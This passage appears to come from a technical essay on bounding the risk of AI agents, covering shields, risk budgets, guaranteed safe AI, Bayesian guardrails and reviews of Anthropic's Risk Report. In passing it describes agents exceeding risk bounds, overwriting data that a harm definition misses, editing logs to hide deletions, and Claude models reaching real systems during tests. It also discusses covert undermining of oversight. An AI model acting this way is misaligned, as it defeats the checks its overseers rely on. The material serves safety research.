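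A shield that can't observe the other branches has to assume something about them. The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible everywhere else. For each choice in the current run, it multiplies the increase in the lowest achievable risk by the probability of the run having reached that point, and adds the result to a running total of extra risk. It permits the agent's choices as long as the total is no larger than the difference between the bound and the lowest achievable risk at the start.

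In the three-step example, that difference is ten percentage points, and the first risky action uses nine of them. The run survives with probability 0.9, so a second risky action would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points. Only one point is left, so the shield blocks the action and the risk stays at 19%.

But the agent can exceed the bound by tossing a coin to choose its first action. If it takes the risky action half the time, the total after the first step is 4.5 points. A risky action next brings the total to 9 points in the branch where the agent started harmlessly and to 8.55 points in the other, so the shield permits it in both. The overall risk is then about 23%, because each total leaves out the extra risk in the other branch. In the example with two rooms, the optimistic shield permits both harmful buttons, and the risk is 1.

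The optimistic shield is permissive but not safe. Heck and colleagues proved the weaker guarantee that the choices it permits along any single run could have come from a policy that meets the bound.

The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It permits only the safest actions until the agent has been so careful in the current run that the bound would hold whatever it did later and in the other branches. In the three-step example, the shield blocks the first risky action because the agent might also take the second. Once the agent has taken the harmless action instead, the shield permits the second risky action, and the risk is again 19%. In the two rooms, it blocks both harmful buttons, which reduces the risk to zero although the bound allows 0.5.

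The pessimistic shield is safe but not permissive. It blocks an action only if the agent's choices so far could have come from a policy that violates the bound, but such a policy almost always exists. In the experiments, it permitted the same actions as the classical shield.

### Deciding which risks to permit

*Saturated* shields lie between these extremes. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting any additional policy would make it unsafe. In the example with two rooms, one saturated shield allows the agent to press the harmful button only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right room. A third lets the agent press it with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. All three keep the risk at or below 0.5. The best one depends on which room contains the more useful work, so the mathematics doesn't determine it.

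For a bound strictly between 0 and 1, the guarantees are as follows.

| Shield | Does every agent meet the bound? | Does every agent that already meets it stay unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| classical | yes, if any policy can | no |
| δ-shield | no | no |
| optimistic | no | yes |
| pessimistic | yes | no |
| saturated | yes | no, but the shield couldn't safely permit more |

Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof doesn't give a way to compute one. They approximate one from a log of the agent's earlier choices. Their program starts with the classical shield and goes through the log one choice at a time. It adds each choice to the permitted ones, recomputes the worst risk any agent could then reach, and removes the choice if this risk exceeds the bound. The order matters, because an unimportant choice early in the log can leave too little room under the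 bound for a more useful one later.

The program can also build the shield during operation by adding choices, but only after each run ends. If it updated the shield during a run, an agent in the left room could get permission to press the harmful button there, and in another possible run from the same starting point, it could get permission to press the one on the right. Each update would look safe on its own, but together they would permit both buttons.

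The experiments used four simulated tasks with between 15 and about 87,000 states. The next table shows the results under a 20% bound for an agent that pursued its reward without regard to safety. Each pair of numbers gives the risk with the shield, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built from a log |
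|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% |
| power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

In two tasks, the δ-shield permitted every action and the agent exceeded the bound. On the large map, it met the bound and permitted more actions than the shield built from a log. But when Heck and colleagues lowered the bound to 5% on the same map, the δ-shield permitted 16% of actions, no more than the classical shield. The shield built from a log permitted 26% and kept the risk at 5.0%.

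The corridor illustrates a drawback of shields that follows from the impossibility theorem, which is that they can block actions unnecessarily. The agent met the bound without any shield, yet the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions, and even the shield built from a log blocked 3%.

In most cases, the shield built from a log came close to its best performance after about 40,000 choices. It treats two runs as different if their histories differ at any point, so it falls back on the safest actions whenever the agent does something new. This would be a serious problem for a language-model agent, whose runs almost never repeat exactly. A variant that uses only the present state learns faster and needs less memory. It did slightly better than the full version in power management, but on the small drone map it permitted only 24% of actions, compared with 66% for the full version.

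### A budget for the rest of the run

The theorem assumes that the agent only proposes actions. If the agent also has to say in advance how it will divide the permitted risk between branches, the shield no longer has to guess. The agent starts with a *risk budget* equal to the bound. Before each step, it assigns a budget to every possible next state, under two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no higher than the present budget.
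- Each new budget is at least as high as the lowest achievable risk in that state, which is 1 in the bad state.

The budget therefore never rises on average, and it equals 1 if the run reaches the bad state. By the same argument as for the gambler who starts with one cent, the probability of reaching the bad state is at most the initial budget.

In the example with two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and must decide how much to assign to each room before it knows which one it will enter. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and then the shield permits the harmful button only on the left. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each room and press the harmful button half the time.

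For the database agent, budgets of 1% in "working", 10% in "exposed" and 0 in "finished" meet both conditions, even if the agent runs every command. These numbers match the certificate in the section on model checking, and a risk budget is in effect a certificate whose values the agent sets during the run.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the shield permits every policy that meets the bound if it is given the exact lowest achievable risk in every state. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent now provides information about branches that the shield can't observe. However, the agent also has to learn how to divide its budget. An existing language-model agent doesn't produce these budget numbers, so it would need new training or a separate program to produce them.

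*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a shield that limits the expected total cost of a run, where the designers decide which events have a cost. The shield tracks the remaining budget during the run and doesn't need a model. A neural network called a *critic* estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the estimated average cost of the agent's proposed actions exceeds the remaining budget, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest estimate just often enough to bring the average back within the budget. For example, with a budget of 0.5, an agent that always proposes an action with a cost of 1 gets to take it half the time if the alternative has no cost.

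A classical shield would block the costly action altogether. A shield that limits the cost of each run would also block it, because any run with this action has a cost of 1, which is above the limit of 0.5. ProSh allows the mixture because it limits the average cost over runs.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the critic. If its estimates are wrong by at most Δ and each step's cost counts γ times as much as the previous step's, the expected cost can exceed the initial budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.001, this is 0.2, so the guarantee would be useless for a bound of 1%. The factor γ also makes a failure at step 500 count less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, so the expected cost can stay within its limit even when the probability of failing late in the run is high.

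In four of six simulated robot tasks, ProSh kept the average cost below the limit, either throughout training or after a short initial period. In the other two, where a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, the average cost stayed close to the limit and some training runs exceeded it.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler budget, in which each step has its own risk limit and the limits add up to no more than the bound. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then switching to a safe backup policy is below the limit for that step. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. We can group failures by the last permitted action before them. The probability of a failure in each step's group is at most that step's limit, so the total probability of failure is within the bound. If the backup policy has some risk at the start, we have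 to subtract that risk from the bound before setting the limits.

Equal limits are usually far too strict. A bound of 1% spread over 100 steps leaves 0.01% per step, so the shield would block every risky command of the database agent and every review. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore carry the unused part of the budget forward, subtracting only the risk of failing in the next step. They compared their method with ProbShield, an earlier one in which the agent divides its budget among all possible next states. ProbShield permits more in theory, but agents using their method earned higher rewards in all four tasks because they had fewer numbers to choose at each step.

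### When the probabilities are unknown

All of these guarantees except ProSh's require knowing the environment's transition probabilities. If these are unknown, a program can estimate an interval for each one from data and build a *robust shield*, which is designed for the worst values in those intervals.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues combine intervals for the true probabilities with a risk budget. The agent's budgets for the next step must average no more than its present budget, even under the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. In the experiments, there was 95% confidence that all the intervals contained the true probabilities. If they do, every agent meets the bound while the shield is active, during training and afterwards.

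The bound doesn't include the chance that the data are misleading, which is up to 5% at a 95% confidence level. In those cases, the guarantee doesn't apply. If the agent always failed in them, a shield for a bound of 1% could have an overall risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or almost 6%. A company that wants a total risk of 1% therefore needs a much higher confidence level as well as a stricter bound.

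The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples weren't enough to build a shield, because the intervals were so wide that even the safest policy might have violated the bound. With slightly more data, the shielded agents were much safer than necessary and earned low rewards. Their rewards rose as the intervals narrowed, and with the largest samples they came close to those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

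Shields based on single estimates instead of intervals often gave high rewards early on, but with small and medium samples they frequently failed to keep the probability below the bound. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, so the measured safety rates are rough, but the guarantee for the robust shields comes from the proof.

The database agent would go through the same stages. The 1,000 recorded tasks in the previous section gave a worst-case risk of 1.4%, so a robust shield for the 1% bound would have to cancel some commands, even though the agent's true risk is 0.5%. With 10,000 tasks and the same observed rates, the worst-case risk would fall to about 0.7%, so the shield could permit every command.

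Data alone can't rule out a step that has never occurred, so engineers must know which steps are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible step can have. They also need enough samples of dangerous actions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues used a simulator, but on a live database the company would have to run risky commands many times to find out how risky they are.

Some guarantees need far more data than anyone could collect. When Goodall and Belardinelli learn the model from visits to each state, the number of visits sufficient for the guarantee grows with the square of the ratio of the look-ahead to the permitted error. With a look-ahead of 100 steps and an error of 0.01%, that square alone is a trillion.

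Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed set of recordings, with no further access to the system. With 90% confidence, every permitted action leaves the agent able to keep its future risk below a threshold. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In Pacman, the average reward in the worst 1% of repetitions with the shield was higher than the average over all repetitions without it. But by design, the shield doesn't count the risk that the agent has already taken, so permitted risks can add up, as in the three-step example, and the threshold isn't a bound on the risk of the whole run.

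An adaptive shield keeps learning while it is in use. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, normally recompute the shield after every 1,000 training runs. They found that a cautious shield can prevent its own improvement, because when it blocks an action that too little is known about, no new data about that action can be collected. To avoid this, they let the agent ignore the shield and pick a random action in 5% of steps, which gives up any strict guarantee during training.

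In one of their tasks, an agent had to collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, 99.2% of its final runs were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, 3.9% were unsafe, slightly fewer than the 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities. But the agent's average reward was only 8.3 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.9 with the other shield.

The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield allowed the dangerous road, and 40.1% of runs were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it blocked that road, and no runs were unsafe.

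### What every shield assumes

A shield's guarantee applies to the real system only if the model is correct. For a robust shield, the true probabilities must lie within the intervals. The shield must also recognise the current state. In the software that Pranger and Könighofer describe, the user usually has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into model states. If this function reports a live database as a test copy, the shield looks up the wrong risk and permits the wrong action.

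The shield must be able to stop each action before it takes effect. This is easy if the database agent submits one command at a time. If it submits a script with 20 commands, the shield has to judge the whole script before it runs, because it may not be able to interrupt it. The shield also has to check an email before it leaves the company, because the email can't be recalled afterwards. A car can't stop instantly, so the model of the car has to include the braking distance, and the shield has to intervene while the car still has room to stop.

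Finally, a blocked action must have a safe alternative. Pranger and Könighofer suggest braking or doing nothing, but neither is always safe. Halting a household robot after it has left the stove on doesn't turn the stove off, and stopping an agent halfway through a change to a database can leave the data unusable. If no action meets the threshold, their shield permits the least dangerous one, and the risk then exceeds the threshold.

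## What happens to the bound when the model or the specification is wrong?

A model checker, a certificate or a shield proves a bound for a particular model and a particular definition of "bad". The real system can still cause harm if the model leaves out something important or the definition leaves out a harm.

Suppose a model checker computes a risk of 0.001% per task for a database agent. If a real task ends in harm, at least one of these is true:

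- The model is right, and the agent reaches a state that the definition counts as bad. The probability of this is at most 0.001%.
- The model is badly wrong. For example, the supposed test copy may share its storage with the live database.
- The agent causes a harm that the definition doesn't count, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger.

The real risk is at most the sum of three probabilities: the verified bound, the chance that the model is badly wrong, and the chance of a harm outside the definition of the bad event. If the verified bound is 0.001%, the chance that the model is badly wrong is 1%, and no harms fall outside the definition, we can guarantee only that the risk is at most 1.001%. The exact risk depends on how dangerous the agent is when the model is wrong.

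| Chance that the model is badly wrong | Risk per task if it is | Overall risk per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.101% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.001% |

In the third row, the overall risk is about 100 times the computed risk and would hardly change even if the computed risk were zero. Further work on the proof would be wasted, so the company should work on the model instead.

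Over 1,000 tasks, the computed risks add up to about 1%. The chance that the model is wrong stays at 1%, because the model is either right for all the tasks or wrong for all of them, so the chance of at least one deletion is at most about 2%. But if the model is wrong and the real risk is 10% per task, the company should expect about 100 deletions.

The 1% figure is hard to justify. Even if engineers had verified 100 similar systems and none of the models had turned out to omit anything serious, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a serious omission in the next model would still be 3%. Test runs on the real system help, because they include whatever the model omits. But it takes about 300,000 clean runs to support a bound of 0.001%, and the testers have to notice every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to define.

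### How models and definitions go wrong

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. In a model of the intended test, the probability of breaking into a real company's system is zero. A model checker would have computed this correctly, but the result would have been useless because the actual test had internet access.

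The first search for such incidents was incomplete too. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

An agent that uses a model to choose its actions can make the model's errors more harmful. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, warns that planning can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an agent can do a task in ten ways, each with a real risk of 1%. The model is right about nine of them but gives the tenth a risk of zero. An agent that always picks the way with the lowest computed risk will pick the tenth every time, so the prediction it relies on will be wrong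 in every run.

An agent can learn to exploit gaps in the definition in the same way. If the company penalises it only for deleting live data, the agent may learn to overwrite old records with blanks whenever that finishes the task faster. The formula P≤0.01[F bad] still holds after the data are lost, because the definition of "bad" doesn't include overwriting. The company can add overwriting, but it then has to consider locking, corrupting and leaking data as well.

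Some harms are hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the definition needs a detailed model of the world. One could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

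### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of dangerous AI systems write down the model and the definition of the bad event, and prove a bound from them. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability of violating it, in a form that other people can check. In a small example, the world model is an MDP, the specification is a PCTL formula and the verifier is a model checker.

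Under the definition, the world model should include every potential future effect that matters to the specification, and overestimate these effects where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the developer uses a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, which may come from machine learning. At level 4, there is a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the requirement holds in every possible world. Specifications have their own scale, which ends at level 7 with a complete formal account of everything humans might want in any context.

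The argument for this effort is that testing has limits. Test inputs may differ from real use, and Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that the inputs will change. A secret trigger planted by a saboteur can also be as hard to find as the key to a cipher. For systems above some level of risk, Dalrymple and colleagues want the developer to supply quantitative evidence of safety, from theory, experiments or both. They compare this with bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped to reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

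The comparison with bridges supports a weaker conclusion than the proposal needs. Structural theory made bridges much safer, but it gives engineers estimates with safety margins, and the failure rates come from counting how many real bridges fail. The comparison is evidence for using models in addition to tests, but it provides little evidence about whether a proof can replace counting failures.

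Dalrymple was at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder that set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Most objections concern the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one application, a machine that makes DNA to order, with a guarantee that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound. To predict directly whether a new virus would harm people, the model would have to cover what the virus does in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which is much simpler than a human cell.

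Even with perfect laws of nature, predicting what a system will do requires knowing its present state. Researchers at Google and their partners produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, about a millionth of the brain. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans. The missing facts have to come from data, and predictions have to allow for what remains unknown.

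Another objection is that a proof about a design doesn't show that the machine built from it matches the design. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of its landing system's computer design. Verification could rule out certain design errors, but not a defective transistor, a torn parachute or a boulder at the landing site. Someone using an AI system over the internet can't even check that the neural network answering them is the one the certificate covers.

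Advocates reply that a world model can be conservative instead of precise. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as open choices, like the actions in an MDP, and proving the bound for every behaviour in a specified range. This requires no theory of psychology. But if the range includes an administrator who gives the agent unrestricted access and approves everything it proposes, the worst-case risk may be 1. If the range excludes such an administrator, the company has assumed that no administrator will do this.

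The specification can also cover a narrow domain. The DNA machine could accept only sequences from an approved list, and the specification could require that it never makes anything else. Engineers can prove this about the software and a few mechanical parts without simulating a body. This reduces the chance that the model is wrong, but somebody still has to decide which sequences are harmless enough to approve. A narrower specification also leaves out more harms. For example, a customer might join two approved sequences into a dangerous one.

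Checks during operation can catch some errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the important parts of a world model to be open to monitoring at run time. If the database model predicts that 1% of working steps lead to "exposed" and the monitor measures 5%, it can soon flag the model as wrong and hand over to a human. This works for errors that show up in ordinary behaviour, but if the model omits an event that happens only once, such as a backup system failing on the day it is needed, the first sign of the error may be the loss of the data.

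A verifier can include uncertainty about the model in its result. Suppose the proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy that always satisfies the specification in the model also does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 100 steps and ε = 1%, this is 37%. To get 99%, ε has to be about 0.01%. The formula shows how accurate the model must be, but not how to find ε.

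They also have two more general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and other people can then look for mistakes, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The second is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing. To carry out a plan, an AI has to predict one course of events, which it is steering and can correct on the way, while a safety proof has to cover every course that could end badly. The argument also implies that the necessary models might arrive only with the dangerous AI.

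Automated theorem proving reduces the work of verification, and engineers can design new software to be easy to verify, but neither makes it easier to check whether the world model is right. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified software, but argues that this does not replace work on the safety of AI itself, and that a plan to build only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

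A verified bound is useful for a machine with known physics and a short list of possible accidents, because there are good enough answers to the concern that the model or specification is wrong. But for a general agent with internet access, it would be hard to defend the claim that any existing world model has only a 1% chance of being seriously wrong.

### Keeping many hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to pick the right model in advance. Its program keeps a list of *theories*. Each theory is a complete probabilistic account of what the program will observe, and gives a probability of harm for any action the agent proposes. Every theory starts with a weight, called its *prior*. After each observation, the program multiplies each weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the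 weights so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the new weight is the theory's *posterior*.

A *guardrail* is a shield that uses these weights to compute an upper limit on the probability of harm. Unlike most of the shields in the previous section, it doesn't require the true transition probabilities, or even a list of which states exist.

Suppose the database agent proposes a command and there are two theories about it. Under the "routine" theory, weighted 90%, the risk is 0.1%. Under the "dangerous" theory, weighted 10%, it is 20%. The weighted average is 2.09%, so a guardrail that compares the average with a 5% threshold permits the command. If the dangerous theory is true, the guardrail has underestimated the risk almost tenfold.

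A more cautious guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of weight and risk, and uses that theory's risk. The product is 0.0009 for "routine" and 0.02 for "dangerous", so the guardrail uses a risk of 20% and rejects the command. If later observations reduce the weight of the dangerous theory to 0.1%, its product falls to 0.0002, which is below the product for "routine", so the guardrail uses a risk of 0.1% and permits the command.

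Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough observations, the risk under the theory picked in this way is never lower than the true risk. The proof has three main assumptions:

- The observations are independent and all come from the same distribution.
- The theories can be numbered one by one, and no two of them predict exactly the same observations.
- The true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero.

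The theorem guarantees that some number of observations is enough, but doesn't give that number. With fewer observations, the guardrail can underestimate the risk. Assuming that observations are independent is also unrealistic for an agent, because its next observation depends on what it has just done.

### A guarantee for dependent observations

A second theorem does not assume independence. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance. Its upper bound on the risk is the highest risk predicted by any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this bound is at least as high as the true risk at every step and for every proposed action.

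The proof uses Ville's inequality again. Misleading observations can reduce the true theory's weight, but rarely by much. If the observations come from the true theory, 1/(its weight) never rises on average, like the gambler's fortune in the casino. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. In that case, because all the weights add up to 1, the true theory always passes the test and remains in the set. The highest risk in the set is then at least as high as the risk under the true theory.

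The limit applies to a single action, so small risks can add up. To keep the total risk over 25 actions to at most 1%, we could set δ to 0.5% and the threshold to 0.02% per action, since 0.5% + 25 × 0.02% = 1%. We include δ because the guardrail may let anything through when the guarantee fails.

### Too cautious or not cautious enough

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each action, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, an explosion kills the agent and ends the game. The agent's pursuit of high rewards can therefore conflict with safety, much as a company's pursuit of profit can.

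Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists starts with the same weight, about 0.1%. For a guarantee with δ = 5%, α has to be less than one in 20,480. A theory with a weight of 0.005% can then block an action that is safe under every other theory. In 10,000 games, guardrails with very small values of α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, they rejected few actions and the agent often died. For values in between, the results were similar to those of a guardrail that uses the weighted average, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

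At larger values of α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true risk of 50%, these guardrails usually underestimated it. A good average record can therefore hide failures on the dangerous actions that a guardrail is meant to stop.

Outside such games, nobody can list all the theories, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory isn't on the list. If the observations are independent, the weights then move to the listed theories that best predict them. But a theory can predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it also gives each theory a smaller prior, so α has to be smaller and more theories can block an action.

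The method can protect against one kind of error in the definition of harm. Suppose one theory defines harm as the loss of live data, and another defines it as a deletion shown in the log. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so data cannot distinguish them. If the agent deletes a table and then edits the log, the observations favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues show that, for small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the log first becomes inaccurate. If tampering with the log also counts as harm under the lost-data theory, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

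All of this assumes exact weights, which take far too long to compute for any rich set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the weights and to search for the cautious theory. The proofs don't cover the network's errors, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to limit excessive caution and how to turn a definition of harm in ordinary language into a quantity with a probability.

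### How a frontier developer argues that the risk is low

Developers of the most capable models don't currently derive their overall risk from a world model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a structured argument in words. One part covers *misalignment*, here the risk that a model uses its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic rates this risk as low, up from very low in its previous report, and supports the rating with eight claims.

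The structure resembles the sum at the start of this section. Some claims cover misalignment that Anthropic has observed, and others cover misalignment that its tests may have missed. The argument for most of these combines how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do and whether Anthropic would stop it in time. Claim 7, "threat modeling is sufficient", covers everything outside the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. It has the same role as the assumption that a world model and a specification omit nothing important.

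Several claims in Anthropic's argument depend on Claim 1, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. If Claim 1 is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is little sabotage. But one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, so multiplying their failure rates would make the risk look far too low. The limitations Anthropic lists include stronger covert capabilities than expected, sudden changes with scale, and models that recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

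METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

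The reviewers' reason for agreeing may not apply to the next model. An argument from limited capabilities no longer applies once those capabilities grow, just as a bound for a neural policy no longer applies once the developer retrains the network. The review was also relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

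In November, METR published a review of another part of the report, on AI that automates research, this time with much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two groups of experts can therefore agree on the overall rating and still disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared.

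A proof in the style of Dalrymple and colleagues would let readers trace such a disagreement to a particular assumption or number, which is much harder with arguments in words. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers the companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify or disprove, and thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking these claims and more producing new evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can judge the risk for themselves.
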